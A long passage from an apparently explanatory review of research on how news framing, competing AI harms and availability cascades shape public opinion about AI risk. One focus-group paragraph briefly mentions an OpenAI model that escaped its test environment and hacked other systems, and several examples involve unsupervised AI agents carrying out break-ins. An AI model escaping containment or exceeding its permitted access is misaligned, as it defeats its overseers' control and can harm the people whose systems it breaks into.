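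Iyengar's result complicates the advice to find a victim. In the experiment with 1,794 people described earlier, stories about a single victim of AI raised concern more than statistical stories did. If Iyengar's result also holds for AI, a story about one woman who loses her flat after a wrong refusal could make readers more worried but less likely to blame the agency that bought the software. They might wonder why she didn't appeal, or blame the official who signed the letter. Kimberly Gross found a similar trade-off in a 2008 experiment on prison sentencing, where episodic articles stirred stronger emotions but thematic ones were more persuasive overall.

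AI stories may work differently from stories about poverty. Viewers could blame a poor person for being poor, but a claimant wrongly refused by a computer has done nothing that obviously invites blame. A reporter can also combine the two approaches by opening with the claimant and then explaining that 19,999 other people got the same letter. A good test would show people the claimant's story with and without the information about the others and ask who should fix the problem.

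The professionals whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about what or who was responsible for biased results. They most often blamed the data. One said there was "no such thing as bias in an AI", while another argued that developers could not "blindly close our eyes" and use the data as an excuse. In the case of the refused benefits, blaming the data suggests correcting the records that go into the scoring system, whereas holding developers responsible suggests that they should have caught the error before anyone used the system.

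### How framing differs from agenda-setting and availability

Agenda-setting and the availability heuristic both depend on how easily something comes to mind, but Dietram Scheufele and David Tewksbury argued in 2007 that framing depends mainly on applicability, which is how relevant people think an idea is to the subject in front of them. A reader may remember the delivery company's break-in and know about layoffs without connecting the two until she reads a story that uses the labour frame.

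Agenda-setting and framing therefore make different predictions. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI break-ins but told the stories the same way, agenda-setting predicts that more people would call AI an important issue. If newspapers ran the same number of stories but switched from loss of control to layoffs, framing predicts that people would favour different remedies, even if they ranked AI's importance the same as before.

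One simple model treats a person's opinion as a weighted sum:

opinion = sum of (weight × value) for each consideration

Suppose a voter is deciding whether companies should need a licence to run AI agents. She rates the safety benefits at +8 and the cost to small firms at −4. The table shows her opinion of licences when these two considerations are given different weights.

| What she has read | Weight on safety | Weight on cost | Opinion |
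|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | +2.0 |
| An article stressing safety | 0.8 | 0.2 | +5.6 |
| An article stressing cost | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.6 |

She moves from support to opposition, although she still thinks licences are as safe and as costly as before. She has changed how much weight she gives to considerations within a single issue, whereas priming shifts weight between whole issues.

She could also change her mind because she learned something. If an article convinced her that licences cost twice as much as she had thought, the value would fall from −4 to −8, and with equal weights her opinion would drop from 2 to 0. A researcher who saw only the drop could not tell whether new information or a new emphasis had caused it.

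In a second experiment on the Klan rally, Nelson and colleagues tested whether frames change how much weight people give to an idea or how easily it comes to mind. They asked people how important free speech and public order were to the decision, and timed their responses to words connected with each. The frames changed the importance ratings but not the response times, which supports the view that framing differs from making an idea easier to recall.

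Scheufele and Tewksbury also suspected that framing requires people to pay more attention than agenda-setting does. A person can pick up from headlines alone that AI is in the news, but she has to read an article to learn that a layoff led to the break-in. In experiments, participants who skip the text make the measured effect smaller:

measured effect = effect on people who read the text × share who read it

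If an article moves its readers by 10 points but only 70% of participants read it, the researchers will measure an average shift of 7 points. This is one reason *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* recommends taking account of questions that test attention. But most people outside an experiment would skim or skip the article, so the smaller figure may be more realistic.

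### Is it the frame or the facts?

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports one of the larger framing experiments on AI. The sample was 2,142 Americans recruited online, after removing those who had not paid attention. Some read a short text about AI's environmental benefits, some read one about its environmental harms, and a control group read neither. Half the texts cited a scientist and half cited a news article. Brodeur and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

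The table shows how far each text moved people from the control group, on scales from −100 to 100.

| Question | Text about benefits | Text about costs |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI's effect on humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

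Readers of the two texts ended up about 50 points apart on AI's environmental effect but less than 10 points apart on regulation. So a text can change people's beliefs about an AI harm much more than their views on what should be done about it. Citing a scientist rather than a journalist made almost no difference.

Brodeur and colleagues call this framing, but the two texts contained different facts about different technologies. The text about benefits gave an estimate that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050. The text about costs said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. A reader who had never heard either figure could reasonably change her opinion because of it. People who read any of the texts rated themselves as less informed about the subject than the control group did, which suggests that much of the content was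 new to them.

The results are therefore good evidence that a short text can change opinions about AI, but they don't show how much of the change came from emphasis. Researchers could measure that by giving everyone both figures and varying only which one appears in the headline and how much space each gets.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closer to holding the facts constant. They took explanatory articles about AI and wrote two versions of each, with the same content in different words. In one version, for instance, nobody understands how language models "think", and in the other nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Critics worry that describing AI in human terms makes it seem more capable than it is and may shift blame from companies to machines.

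In the main experiment, 718 Americans each read one of two versions and answered questions before and after. Hou and colleagues compared the results using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. On 12 of 13 measures, the data favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference, and the result on the other measure was inconclusive. The measures included whether people held the user, the developer or the AI itself responsible for harm.

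Another 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. Afterwards, they took a darker view of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The Bayes factor for the first change was about 147,000, which is extremely strong evidence that it wasn't due to chance. But there was no clear evidence that they had become more worried about losing control of AI, and they were no more inclined to blame developers. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. Their comparison somewhat favors substance, however, because they compared this group only with its own earlier answers, and spending half an hour thinking about AI may have been enough to change some people's answers.

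Wording may matter more in other settings. In a German experiment with 862 people, readers of a news-style article trusted AI more when the writer described it in machine-like terms. People also tend to see chatbots as human-like already, so an article's wording could add little.

A writer can also change the tone while keeping the subject the same. Researchers had 1,200 Americans read fearful, hopeful or mixed appeals about existential and catastrophic risks from AI, or no appeal. Fearful appeals raised people's sense of danger the most, which made them better at what Entman calls defining the problem. Hopeful appeals were better at recommending a remedy, because they increased support for regulation the most, partly by making people think that it would work. A campaigner who judges messages by how much they frighten people might therefore miss the one that builds the most support for regulation.

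Much of the practical advice on framing AI rests on comparing people who read a message with people who read nothing. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm, and to explain how people can design AI openly and reduce its biases. Its research included three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults, in which the control group answered the questions without reading a message first. A difference between the groups could therefore come from the particular frame or from reading any explanation of AI at all. The surveys ran between July 2022 and March 2023, when many people had not heard of ChatGPT or had only just heard of it.

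### Messages meant to make people act

Campaigners often want to know which AI harm to talk about, which is a different question from how to describe a given harm. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four random messages and asked which would make them most likely to take action, such as signing a petition, and which least likely.

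Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk came last and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. A single message could shift a theme's average considerably. Mental health, for example, did poorly mainly because people disliked a message in which the speaker described an AI therapist that made them doubt what was real.

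A simple way to score this kind of test shows what it can and can't measure:

score = (times chosen as most likely − times chosen as least likely) ÷ times shown

Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores of messages shown equally often must add up to zero. Some theme must therefore come first and another last, whether all six motivate people or none do. The results show that these people found messages about existential risk less motivating than messages about jobs, but they don't show that the existential risk messages fail to motivate anyone, because every group saw a message and nobody checked who later signed anything.

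The paper argues that campaigners should start with everyday harms and use the resulting support to win rules that also guard against catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore had a reason to welcome this result, but it also went against their own experience, since they write that early warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act. Their explanations for the low score, such as people's reluctance to think about death, are more speculative, and they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

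People in their focus groups cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. This resembles what Iyengar found after episodic stories about poverty. A campaign meant to get people to call their representatives might instead persuade them to retrain if it shows one worker after another losing a job.

Existential risk might also work better as part of a longer story than in competition with other themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. The most effective case for safety rules began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others,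 and ended with possible catastrophes. This is a consultancy's summary of small group discussions, so it justifies testing the sequence in a proper experiment but doesn't prove that it works.

Polls also show that support for AI rules depends on how pollsters present them. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of approaches. Support for oversight ranged from 59%, for national-security testing of the most capable models, to 78%. The institute, which campaigns on the subject, stresses that oversight won every time. The 19-point range isn't purely a framing effect, because the questions described different policies as well as stressing different reasons. In an agree-or-disagree question, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch, but that format tends to inflate support because some people agree with almost anything.

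### Rival frames and fading effects

In most of these experiments, people read only one side and then answered questions. Outside such experiments, a company can answer a story about loss of control with one about lost innovation. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how people respond to rival frames about limits on urban growth and about a rally by an extremist group. They had first asked other people to judge how strong each argument was.

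Chong and Druckman found that a strong frame could move opinion when people heard nothing else. When people heard strong frames on both sides, the effects tended to cancel out. A strong frame usually beat a weak one, even when people heard the weak one twice. They concluded that competition between frames changes their effects but doesn't eliminate them, and that the quality of an argument matters more than how often people hear it.

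In the AI licence example, the voter who reads both articles might return to equal weights and an opinion of +2, the same as if she had read neither, but she would now know the best case for each side. If the safety article were much more convincing, she might end up at +4.

This suggests that the effects in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment would shrink if people read about both the energy AI saves and the energy it uses. It also suggests that a vivid but unconvincing story about killer robots might influence people less than a plain, well-argued one about benefit refusals, if they see both. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have studied whether one AI harm draws concern away from another.

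Frames for AI may have more influence now than later. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, note that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. Voters who can't yet tell which side their party is on have to rely more on the arguments in front of them. If the parties take clear, opposing positions, many voters may follow their own party and pay less attention to how reporters frame the issue.

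Framing effects also fade. In a later study, Chong and Druckman found that when people heard opposing messages some time apart, the most recent one usually had the greatest influence, because the effect of the earlier one had weakened. But Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese found in 2011 that some framing effects lasted for two weeks, particularly among people with a moderate knowledge of politics.

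Repetition could make up for the fading. Suppose an article moves a reader's opinion by 10 points and half of the effect disappears each week. After three weeks, only 1.25 points remain. But if she reads a similar article every week and the effects add up, the total just after each reading climbs towards 20 points, where each article's 10 points replace the 10 she lost during the week. It is doubtful that the effects simply add up, since the tenth article about runaway agents probably adds less than the first. Hou and colleagues nevertheless leave open the possibility that human-like language matters through repeated exposure, which a single-session experiment cannot detect. Brodeur and colleagues likewise had people read the texts and answer questions in the same survey, so it is unclear whether the 50-point gap would have lasted even a few days.

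## Whether attention to one AI harm crowds out others

Framing experiments show how a story changes people's view of the harm it describes, but not what happens to the harms it leaves out. Attention to one harm crowds out another if the second loses attention because the first gained it. Many critics believe that talk of human extinction does this to present harms. Their case, usually called the distraction argument, has four steps:

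1. Attention is limited.
2. Talk of existential risk takes a large share of it.
3. That share would otherwise go to present harms.
4. So present harms get less attention than they should.

The argument spread in 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, called in an open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Within days, the DAIR Institute (2023) published a reply by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including exploited workers, mass data theft and the concentration of power in a few hands.

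Nature took the same side that June in its editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Its editors objected that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race each other, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation, and that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Neither objection strictly depends on attention being limited. For example, a regulator with unlimited time could still hear mainly from executives.

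The second step looks weak for news as a whole, since existential risk came up in less than 3% of the AI articles in the 27-country study, though it could hold for a particular month or summit. The third step is harder to check because it concerns what people would have done otherwise. Someone who spends 20 minutes reading about extinction might otherwise have read about football, not about another AI harm.

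In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divided the distraction argument into four supposed effects of existential risk talk: more hype and investment, executives who dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, companies that steer discussion towards the future, and politicians who legislate for future AI. For each, they asked whether it was happening, whether the talk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They found little support for most of these claims. For example, funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of existential risk.

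Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs may exist, since removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute. Still, the critics they cite include Nick Clegg, Meta's former president of global affairs. His objections to futuristic predictions are hard to reconcile with the idea that such predictions serve technology companies.

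### Why worries about AI might support one another

The main reply to the crowding-out claim is that attention to one AI harm increases attention to others. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that a new reason to fear something doesn't usually make its other dangers seem less frightening. On this view, a reader alarmed by break-ins would become more suspicious of the software that decides benefit claims.

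Two harms can also share a cause or a remedy. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 article for *TIME*, Brauner and Chan argued that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. One reason, given in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), is that the damage AI does to society now could make other existential risks worse. A rule requiring organisations to keep records of what their AI systems do might help investigators trace a break-in and help a claimant challenge a refusal. But a shared remedy addresses both harms only if the people who write the rule have both in mind. Lawmakers thinking only of break-ins might require records from AI agents and exempt scoring systems.

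### Counts, shares and what would have happened anyway

People on both sides often cite changes in coverage, but these can mislead. Suppose newspapers print more stories about both harms in the year after the hypothetical coverage described earlier.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Stories about break-ins | 300 | 900 |
| Stories about wrongful refusals | 20 | 40 |
| Refusals as a share of both | 20 ÷ 320 = 6.3% | 40 ÷ 940 = 4.3% |

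A critic could complain that the refusals' share fell by almost a third, and an opponent could answer that coverage of them doubled. Both would be right, and neither would have shown whether the break-ins crowded out the refusals. For that, they would need to know how many stories about refusals newspapers would have printed if coverage of break-ins had not surged:

stories crowded out = stories without the surge − stories with the surge

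If newspapers would otherwise have printed 60 stories about refusals, the surge crowded out 20 of them, even though coverage doubled. If they would have printed only 25, the surge added 15, perhaps because editors hired AI reporters who then also covered other topics.

The 620 extra stories must have taken space or reporters' time from other coverage, but not necessarily from coverage of other AI harms. They might have replaced court reports or film reviews. Shares of AI coverage hide this possibility because they always add up to 100%, so when one harm's share rises, another's has to fall.

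### Zhu's zero-sum model

In one theory from agenda-setting research, a falling share of attention does matter. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, argued that competition between issues is zero-sum, so one can rise only if another falls. An American network newscast had room for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of *The New York Times* for about eight. Cable channels and newsletters had added news, but Zhu saw little evidence that they had added issues, and audiences had no more time than before. Even when researchers let people name as many important issues as they liked, people named no more than four or five on average.

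Zhu turned this into an equation. With only two issues, it is:

change in P = (b × M × Q) − (c × N × P)

Here P is the share of people who name the refusals as the most important problem, and Q the share who name the break-ins. M is the number of stories about refusals, and N the number about break-ins. The constants b and c measure how strongly a story attracts people from the other issue. The first bracket represents the people who switch to the refusals, and the second represents those who switch away from them.

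If the two kinds of story are equally persuasive, b equals c, and P stops changing when M × Q = N × P. At that point P ÷ Q = M ÷ N, so people are divided between the two issues in the same proportion as the news. Of those who name either harm, the share naming refusals would settle at 6.3% under the first year's coverage and 4.3% under the second year's. Fewer people would name refusals even though newspapers had doubled their coverage of them, because the total number of people who name either harm is assumed never to grow.

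Zhu tested the model on the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession, using 16 national polls and 48 weeks of news from June 1990 to April 1991. Around the government shutdown of October 1990, deficit stories drew people's attention away from the war. War stories drew attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as fighting approached.

The recession, by contrast, gained attention from news about the deficit and the war, apparently because reporters often speculated about how either would affect the economy. Zhu also cites a study of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases in which coverage of one either had no effect on coverage of the others or increased it. AI harms seem closer to these cases than to the deficit and the war. For example, a reporter who explains that nobody was supervising the AI agent behind a break-in can easily mention an unsupervised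 benefits system as well.

The three issues made up only 40% of poll answers, and Zhu had to estimate opinion in the weeks between polls. Broader, more recent work uses Gallup's "most important problem" polls from 1958 to 2020. CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022) reports that competition between issues was more common than cooperation on the American public's agenda over that period. In *Catalyzing Public Opinion Research with Large Language Models*, Peng describes the public's agenda as "essentially competitive".

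The question probably accounts for some of this, because a person who names one or two problems has to leave out the rest. The polls also don't show AI harms competing with each other. One person may answer "AI" because of break-ins and another because of refused benefits, but both answers count toward the same category, so together they could push AI past crime or immigration.

### The finite pool of worry

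Psychologists have a similar theory, called the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, that people have only so much capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one threat they worry less about others. Some earlier researchers thought they had seen this after the 2008 recession, when more people doubted that climate change was real or serious.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test because it suddenly gave people a large new worry. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Their answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the danger to themselves and their families, fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Yet the share of British tweets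 containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%. Climate protests and Australian wildfires during the same period may have kept worry up, although few of the people surveyed had joined a protest.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, likewise found that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They suggest that people may have a finite pool of attention rather than worry. This could also explain the findings of *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, which linked higher numbers of COVID-19 cases and deaths to fewer tweets about climate change between 2019 and 2021. The paper presents this as support for a finite pool of worry, but people can tweet less about a danger without worrying less about it. However, *Climate Anxiety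 in Perspective* cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

If AI harms follow the pattern in the two COVID-19 surveys, a year of stories about break-ins would make refused benefits come to mind less often, but would not make people less concerned about them.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the distraction argument on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

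Hoes and Gilardi showed each group of participants five headlines, with their opening text, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, and their impact if they occurred.

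The table shows how the existential risk headlines changed people's ratings.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
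| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With 69 tests, three or four P values would fall below 0.05 by chance alone, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values upwards.

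The headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Most ratings of immediate risks also rose, consistent with spillover, but only the rise in the first study was significant after adjustment.

The exception is the second study, in which people who had read about existential risk thought immediate risks would have less impact. The adjusted P value of 0.051 only just missed the threshold, so this result is worth taking seriously. But the third study, which was larger and had each person rate more statements, found a small rise. A rough calculation from its unadjusted P value of 0.45 puts the true effect between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as the second study's 0.42 is unlikely. Half the participants in the second study were British and everyone in the third was American, which might explain part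 of the difference.

Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Hoes and Gilardi also concluded that people were much more concerned about immediate risks, but someone can think biased software is more likely than extinction without being more worried about it.

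The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people dismiss present harms. They are weaker evidence about priorities, because when people rate each harm separately, one rating can rise without another falling. Suppose a woman rates her concern about refused benefits at 8 and about break-ins at 6. After reading about rogue agents, she rates them at 8 and 9. She is as concerned about refused benefits as before, but she would now name break-ins if a pollster asked for the most serious AI problem. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in the first two studies, but the effects in the table come from separate ratings.

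The design also fixed what each person read. Outside an experiment, an editor might send the paper's only AI reporter to cover a break-in, so that nobody writes about the refusals. Measuring readers' concern about the story they did see would not detect this loss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that calls the distraction question contested, notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

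### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

In *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, Grunewald (2023) had earlier looked for crowding out in the same places, and complained that people on both sides made confident claims without checking them. Grunewald worked in AI governance and felt closer to those worried about existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues base part of their case on this analysis, so the two are not independent evidence.

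Talk of existential risk surged in the spring of 2023, and Grunewald compared Google searches before and after the surge. Interest in AI ethics rose by 1.0 standard deviations (a measure of how much a figure normally varies), in algorithmic bias by 0.5 and in copyright by 1.3, while interest in lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5. Prominent critics such as Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

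These increases could have been larger without the surge, so Grunewald built a model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. Most of the estimated effects were close to zero. However, interest in existential risk appeared to reduce searches for copyright, although the total still rose, and to benefit the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Grunewald considered all of this weak evidence because other influences on searches could easily have distorted the estimates.

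Funding for work on present AI harms did not suddenly collapse in 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Its support for Gebru's DAIR Institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But grantmakers can take months to reach a decision, so a change in their priorities might have appeared only in later grants, which these figures don't cover.

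Grunewald came to think the dispute was mostly about whether extinction is a real possibility, which measuring attention can't settle. People who believe it is won't accept that discussing it is a distraction, and those who think it is fantasy will regard any time spent on it as wasted.

### When present harms do the crowding out

Attention to present harms could also crowd out attention to catastrophic ones. In the 27-country study, articles about societal risks were seven times as common as articles about existential risk, so if AI harms do compete for space, existential risk is probably crowded out more often. A commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* pointed out that Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't settle this, because even if reading about catastrophic risks doesn't distract people from present harms, the reverse might still happen. Their experiments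 included a group that read only about immediate risks, so the same design could test this.

Some campaigners would welcome such a shift. Trippenbach and colleagues advise starting with everyday harms, and if others followed that advice, they would say less about existential risk in their opening message. The commenter feared that people who see bias or lost jobs as AI's real problem may draw money and talent into fixing those, and accept more powerful systems once the fixes work.

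The blog post contains a different complaint, that arguments about AI ethics had made the word "safety" so unpopular with the Trump administration and many in Congress that they would not listen to warnings about extinction. That would be harmful spillover rather than competition for attention, and the post includes no data to support the claim.

### Worry, news space, budgets and laws

Whether one harm crowds out another depends largely on whether the total is fixed, and this differs from one level to the next.

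The best evidence is about how much individuals worry, and it mostly goes against crowding out. People can become more afraid of AI agents without caring less about people being refused benefits. The harms they talk about or name first are more likely to change.

Each outlet has limited space for news, but the share it gives to AI can grow. Crowding out is most plausible in a small newsroom where one reporter covers all of AI. To test for it, researchers could compare outlets that assigned their AI reporter to cover a major break-in with similar outlets that did not, counting how many stories each group published about other AI harms in the following months.

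Budgets are fixed in the short run, so a funder who pays for both kinds of work can give more to one only by giving less to the other. The 2023 grants that Grunewald examined came from foundations that already supported work on present harms and could increase their spending regardless of what other donors did. A government agency with one budget and a few specialists would face a more direct trade-off.

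Lawmakers also have limited time, but the evidence that attention to one AI harm crowds out others on their agenda is mixed. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out, though the organisers had said that domestic and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues recount that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

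The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once made the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He thinks it has failed both for individual opinions and for the coalitions that lobby for laws. In his view, campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, even though they are generally reluctant to work together.

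## How attention to AI risk spreads, peaks and fades

Public attention to AI as a whole can rise or fall, however that attention is divided among its harms. Scientists' warnings about global warming, for example, attracted little public attention until the extraordinary heat and drought of the summer of 1988. The issue lost some of its prominence within a few years, although the climate was still warming. Some theories explain how alarm spreads from one person to another, and others explain why it fades.

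### How a claim spreads by repetition

An availability cascade is a process in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, which leads to more repetition. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, argued that a striking event usually starts the process and that people join in for informational and reputational reasons. The informational reason is that someone who knows little about a danger can reasonably take other people's alarm as evidence. The reputational reason is that people may repeat what others say to win their approval or avoid their disapproval, whatever they privately think.

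Kuran and Sunstein illustrate the informational motive with five imaginary people who each accept a claim because the people before them seem to believe it. Adding numbers to the example shows how everyone can behave sensibly and still agree on something false.

Ten engineers take turns saying whether a new AI agent poses a serious or minor risk. The two are equally likely at the outset. Each engineer has privately run a test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and hears the earlier engineers' opinions but not their test results. An engineer whose evidence is evenly balanced follows her own test.

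| Engineer | Her own test | Chance that the risk is serious, given her test and what she has heard | What she says |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious | 70% | Serious |
| 2 | Serious | 84% | Serious |
| 3 | Minor | 70% | Serious |
| 4 to 10 | Minor | 70% | Serious |

The third engineer can tell that the first two tests pointed to a serious risk. Her own test pointed the other way, but it cancels out only one of theirs, and the other leaves a 70% chance that the risk is serious. She therefore says "serious" despite her own result. The fourth engineer knows she would have said this whatever her test showed, so he learns nothing from her opinion. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

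All ten engineers say "serious", although eight of the ten tests pointed to a minor risk. If they had shared their results, they would have reached a very different conclusion:

odds of a serious risk = (0.7 ÷ 0.3)² × (0.3 ÷ 0.7)⁸ ≈ 0.006

The chance of that is about 0.6%. It still makes sense for each engineer to listen to the others, because groups following these rules settle on the wrong answer about 15% of the time, while an engineer who trusted only her own test would be wrong 30% of the time.

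Kuran and Sunstein point out that this kind of agreement is fragile because so little information supports it. In this example, only the first two opinions add any information. If someone published the result of a test that is right 90% of the time, and it indicated a minor risk, a listener with no test of her own would lower her estimate from 84% to about 38%.

A cascade also requires that most people know little about the claim themselves and that they differ in how readily they respond to others. If everyone responded at once, opinion would shift suddenly without a cascade, and if people ignored each other, one person's alarm would not spread.

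People can keep agreeing in public to protect their reputations, even after somebody finds better evidence. Kuran and Sunstein describe an official who believes a waste spill is harmless but expresses concern anyway, so that nobody can later call her "weak on the environment". The sixth engineer might likewise have proof that the agent is safe but keep quiet because her colleagues would think her careless. One open dissenter can greatly reduce this pressure to conform. In Solomon Asch's experiments, which Kuran and Sunstein cite, people often gave plainly wrong answers about the length of a line when everyone else in the room did. They did so much less often when one other person disagreed with the group.

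Some people try to start cascades on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call these people "availability entrepreneurs" and say they can work anywhere, including government, business, charities and the media. One of their examples is Lois Gibbs, who campaigned over the buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State. They consider the response to Love Canal excessive, but they credit such campaigns with drawing attention to long-ignored problems.

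By this definition, the Future of Life Institute acted as an availability entrepreneur when it published its 2023 letter, and so did its critics at the DAIR Institute when they replied. A company that promotes stories about AI curing diseases could be one too. The term describes what these groups were trying to do and doesn't imply that they were wrong or insincere.

### Is fear of extinction a cascade?

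Critics could use this theory to argue that concern about AI existential risk has grown mainly because people copy one another. Conditions seem to favour copying. Hardly anyone can check whether AI could cause human extinction, so most people have to rely on others. Famous names attract more signatories to open letters, and someone who signs because Stephen Hawking did adds no new evidence of the risk. An employee at an AI company where everyone discusses extinction may also find it awkward to dismiss the idea.

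People can copy disbelief as well. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a woman who believes a danger is real but pretends to be calm, because a prominent newspaper columnist has dismissed it and could damage her career. If enough people do the same, society might ignore a grave risk. A computer scientist who worried about extinction in 2010 might have kept quiet for this reason. Some of the growth in concern since then could therefore come from people voicing worries they already had.

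The charge also fits the general public poorly. In the 27-country study, less than 3% of AI articles touched on existential risk, which is little repetition for a cascade that supposedly spreads through the news. The share of American voters who thought AI could get out of control in October 2026 was about the same as the share of adults who thought so in August 2025, but a cascade in progress should have raised it.

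A local cascade, within a group whose members mostly talk to each other, is more plausible. AI safety researchers could have convinced one another that extinction is likely, and sceptical engineers that it is absurd. Kuran and Sunstein note that beliefs within such a group may be closer to the truth than those outside it. The gap between the AI experts' forecast of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% could have arisen this way, but it doesn't show which group's members copied each other more or which forecast is nearer the truth.

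Researchers could look for several signs that concern comes from evidence or from copying:

- If concern rises after a new test result or incident, people may be responding to evidence. If it rises after an open letter that reports nothing new, copying is a likelier explanation.
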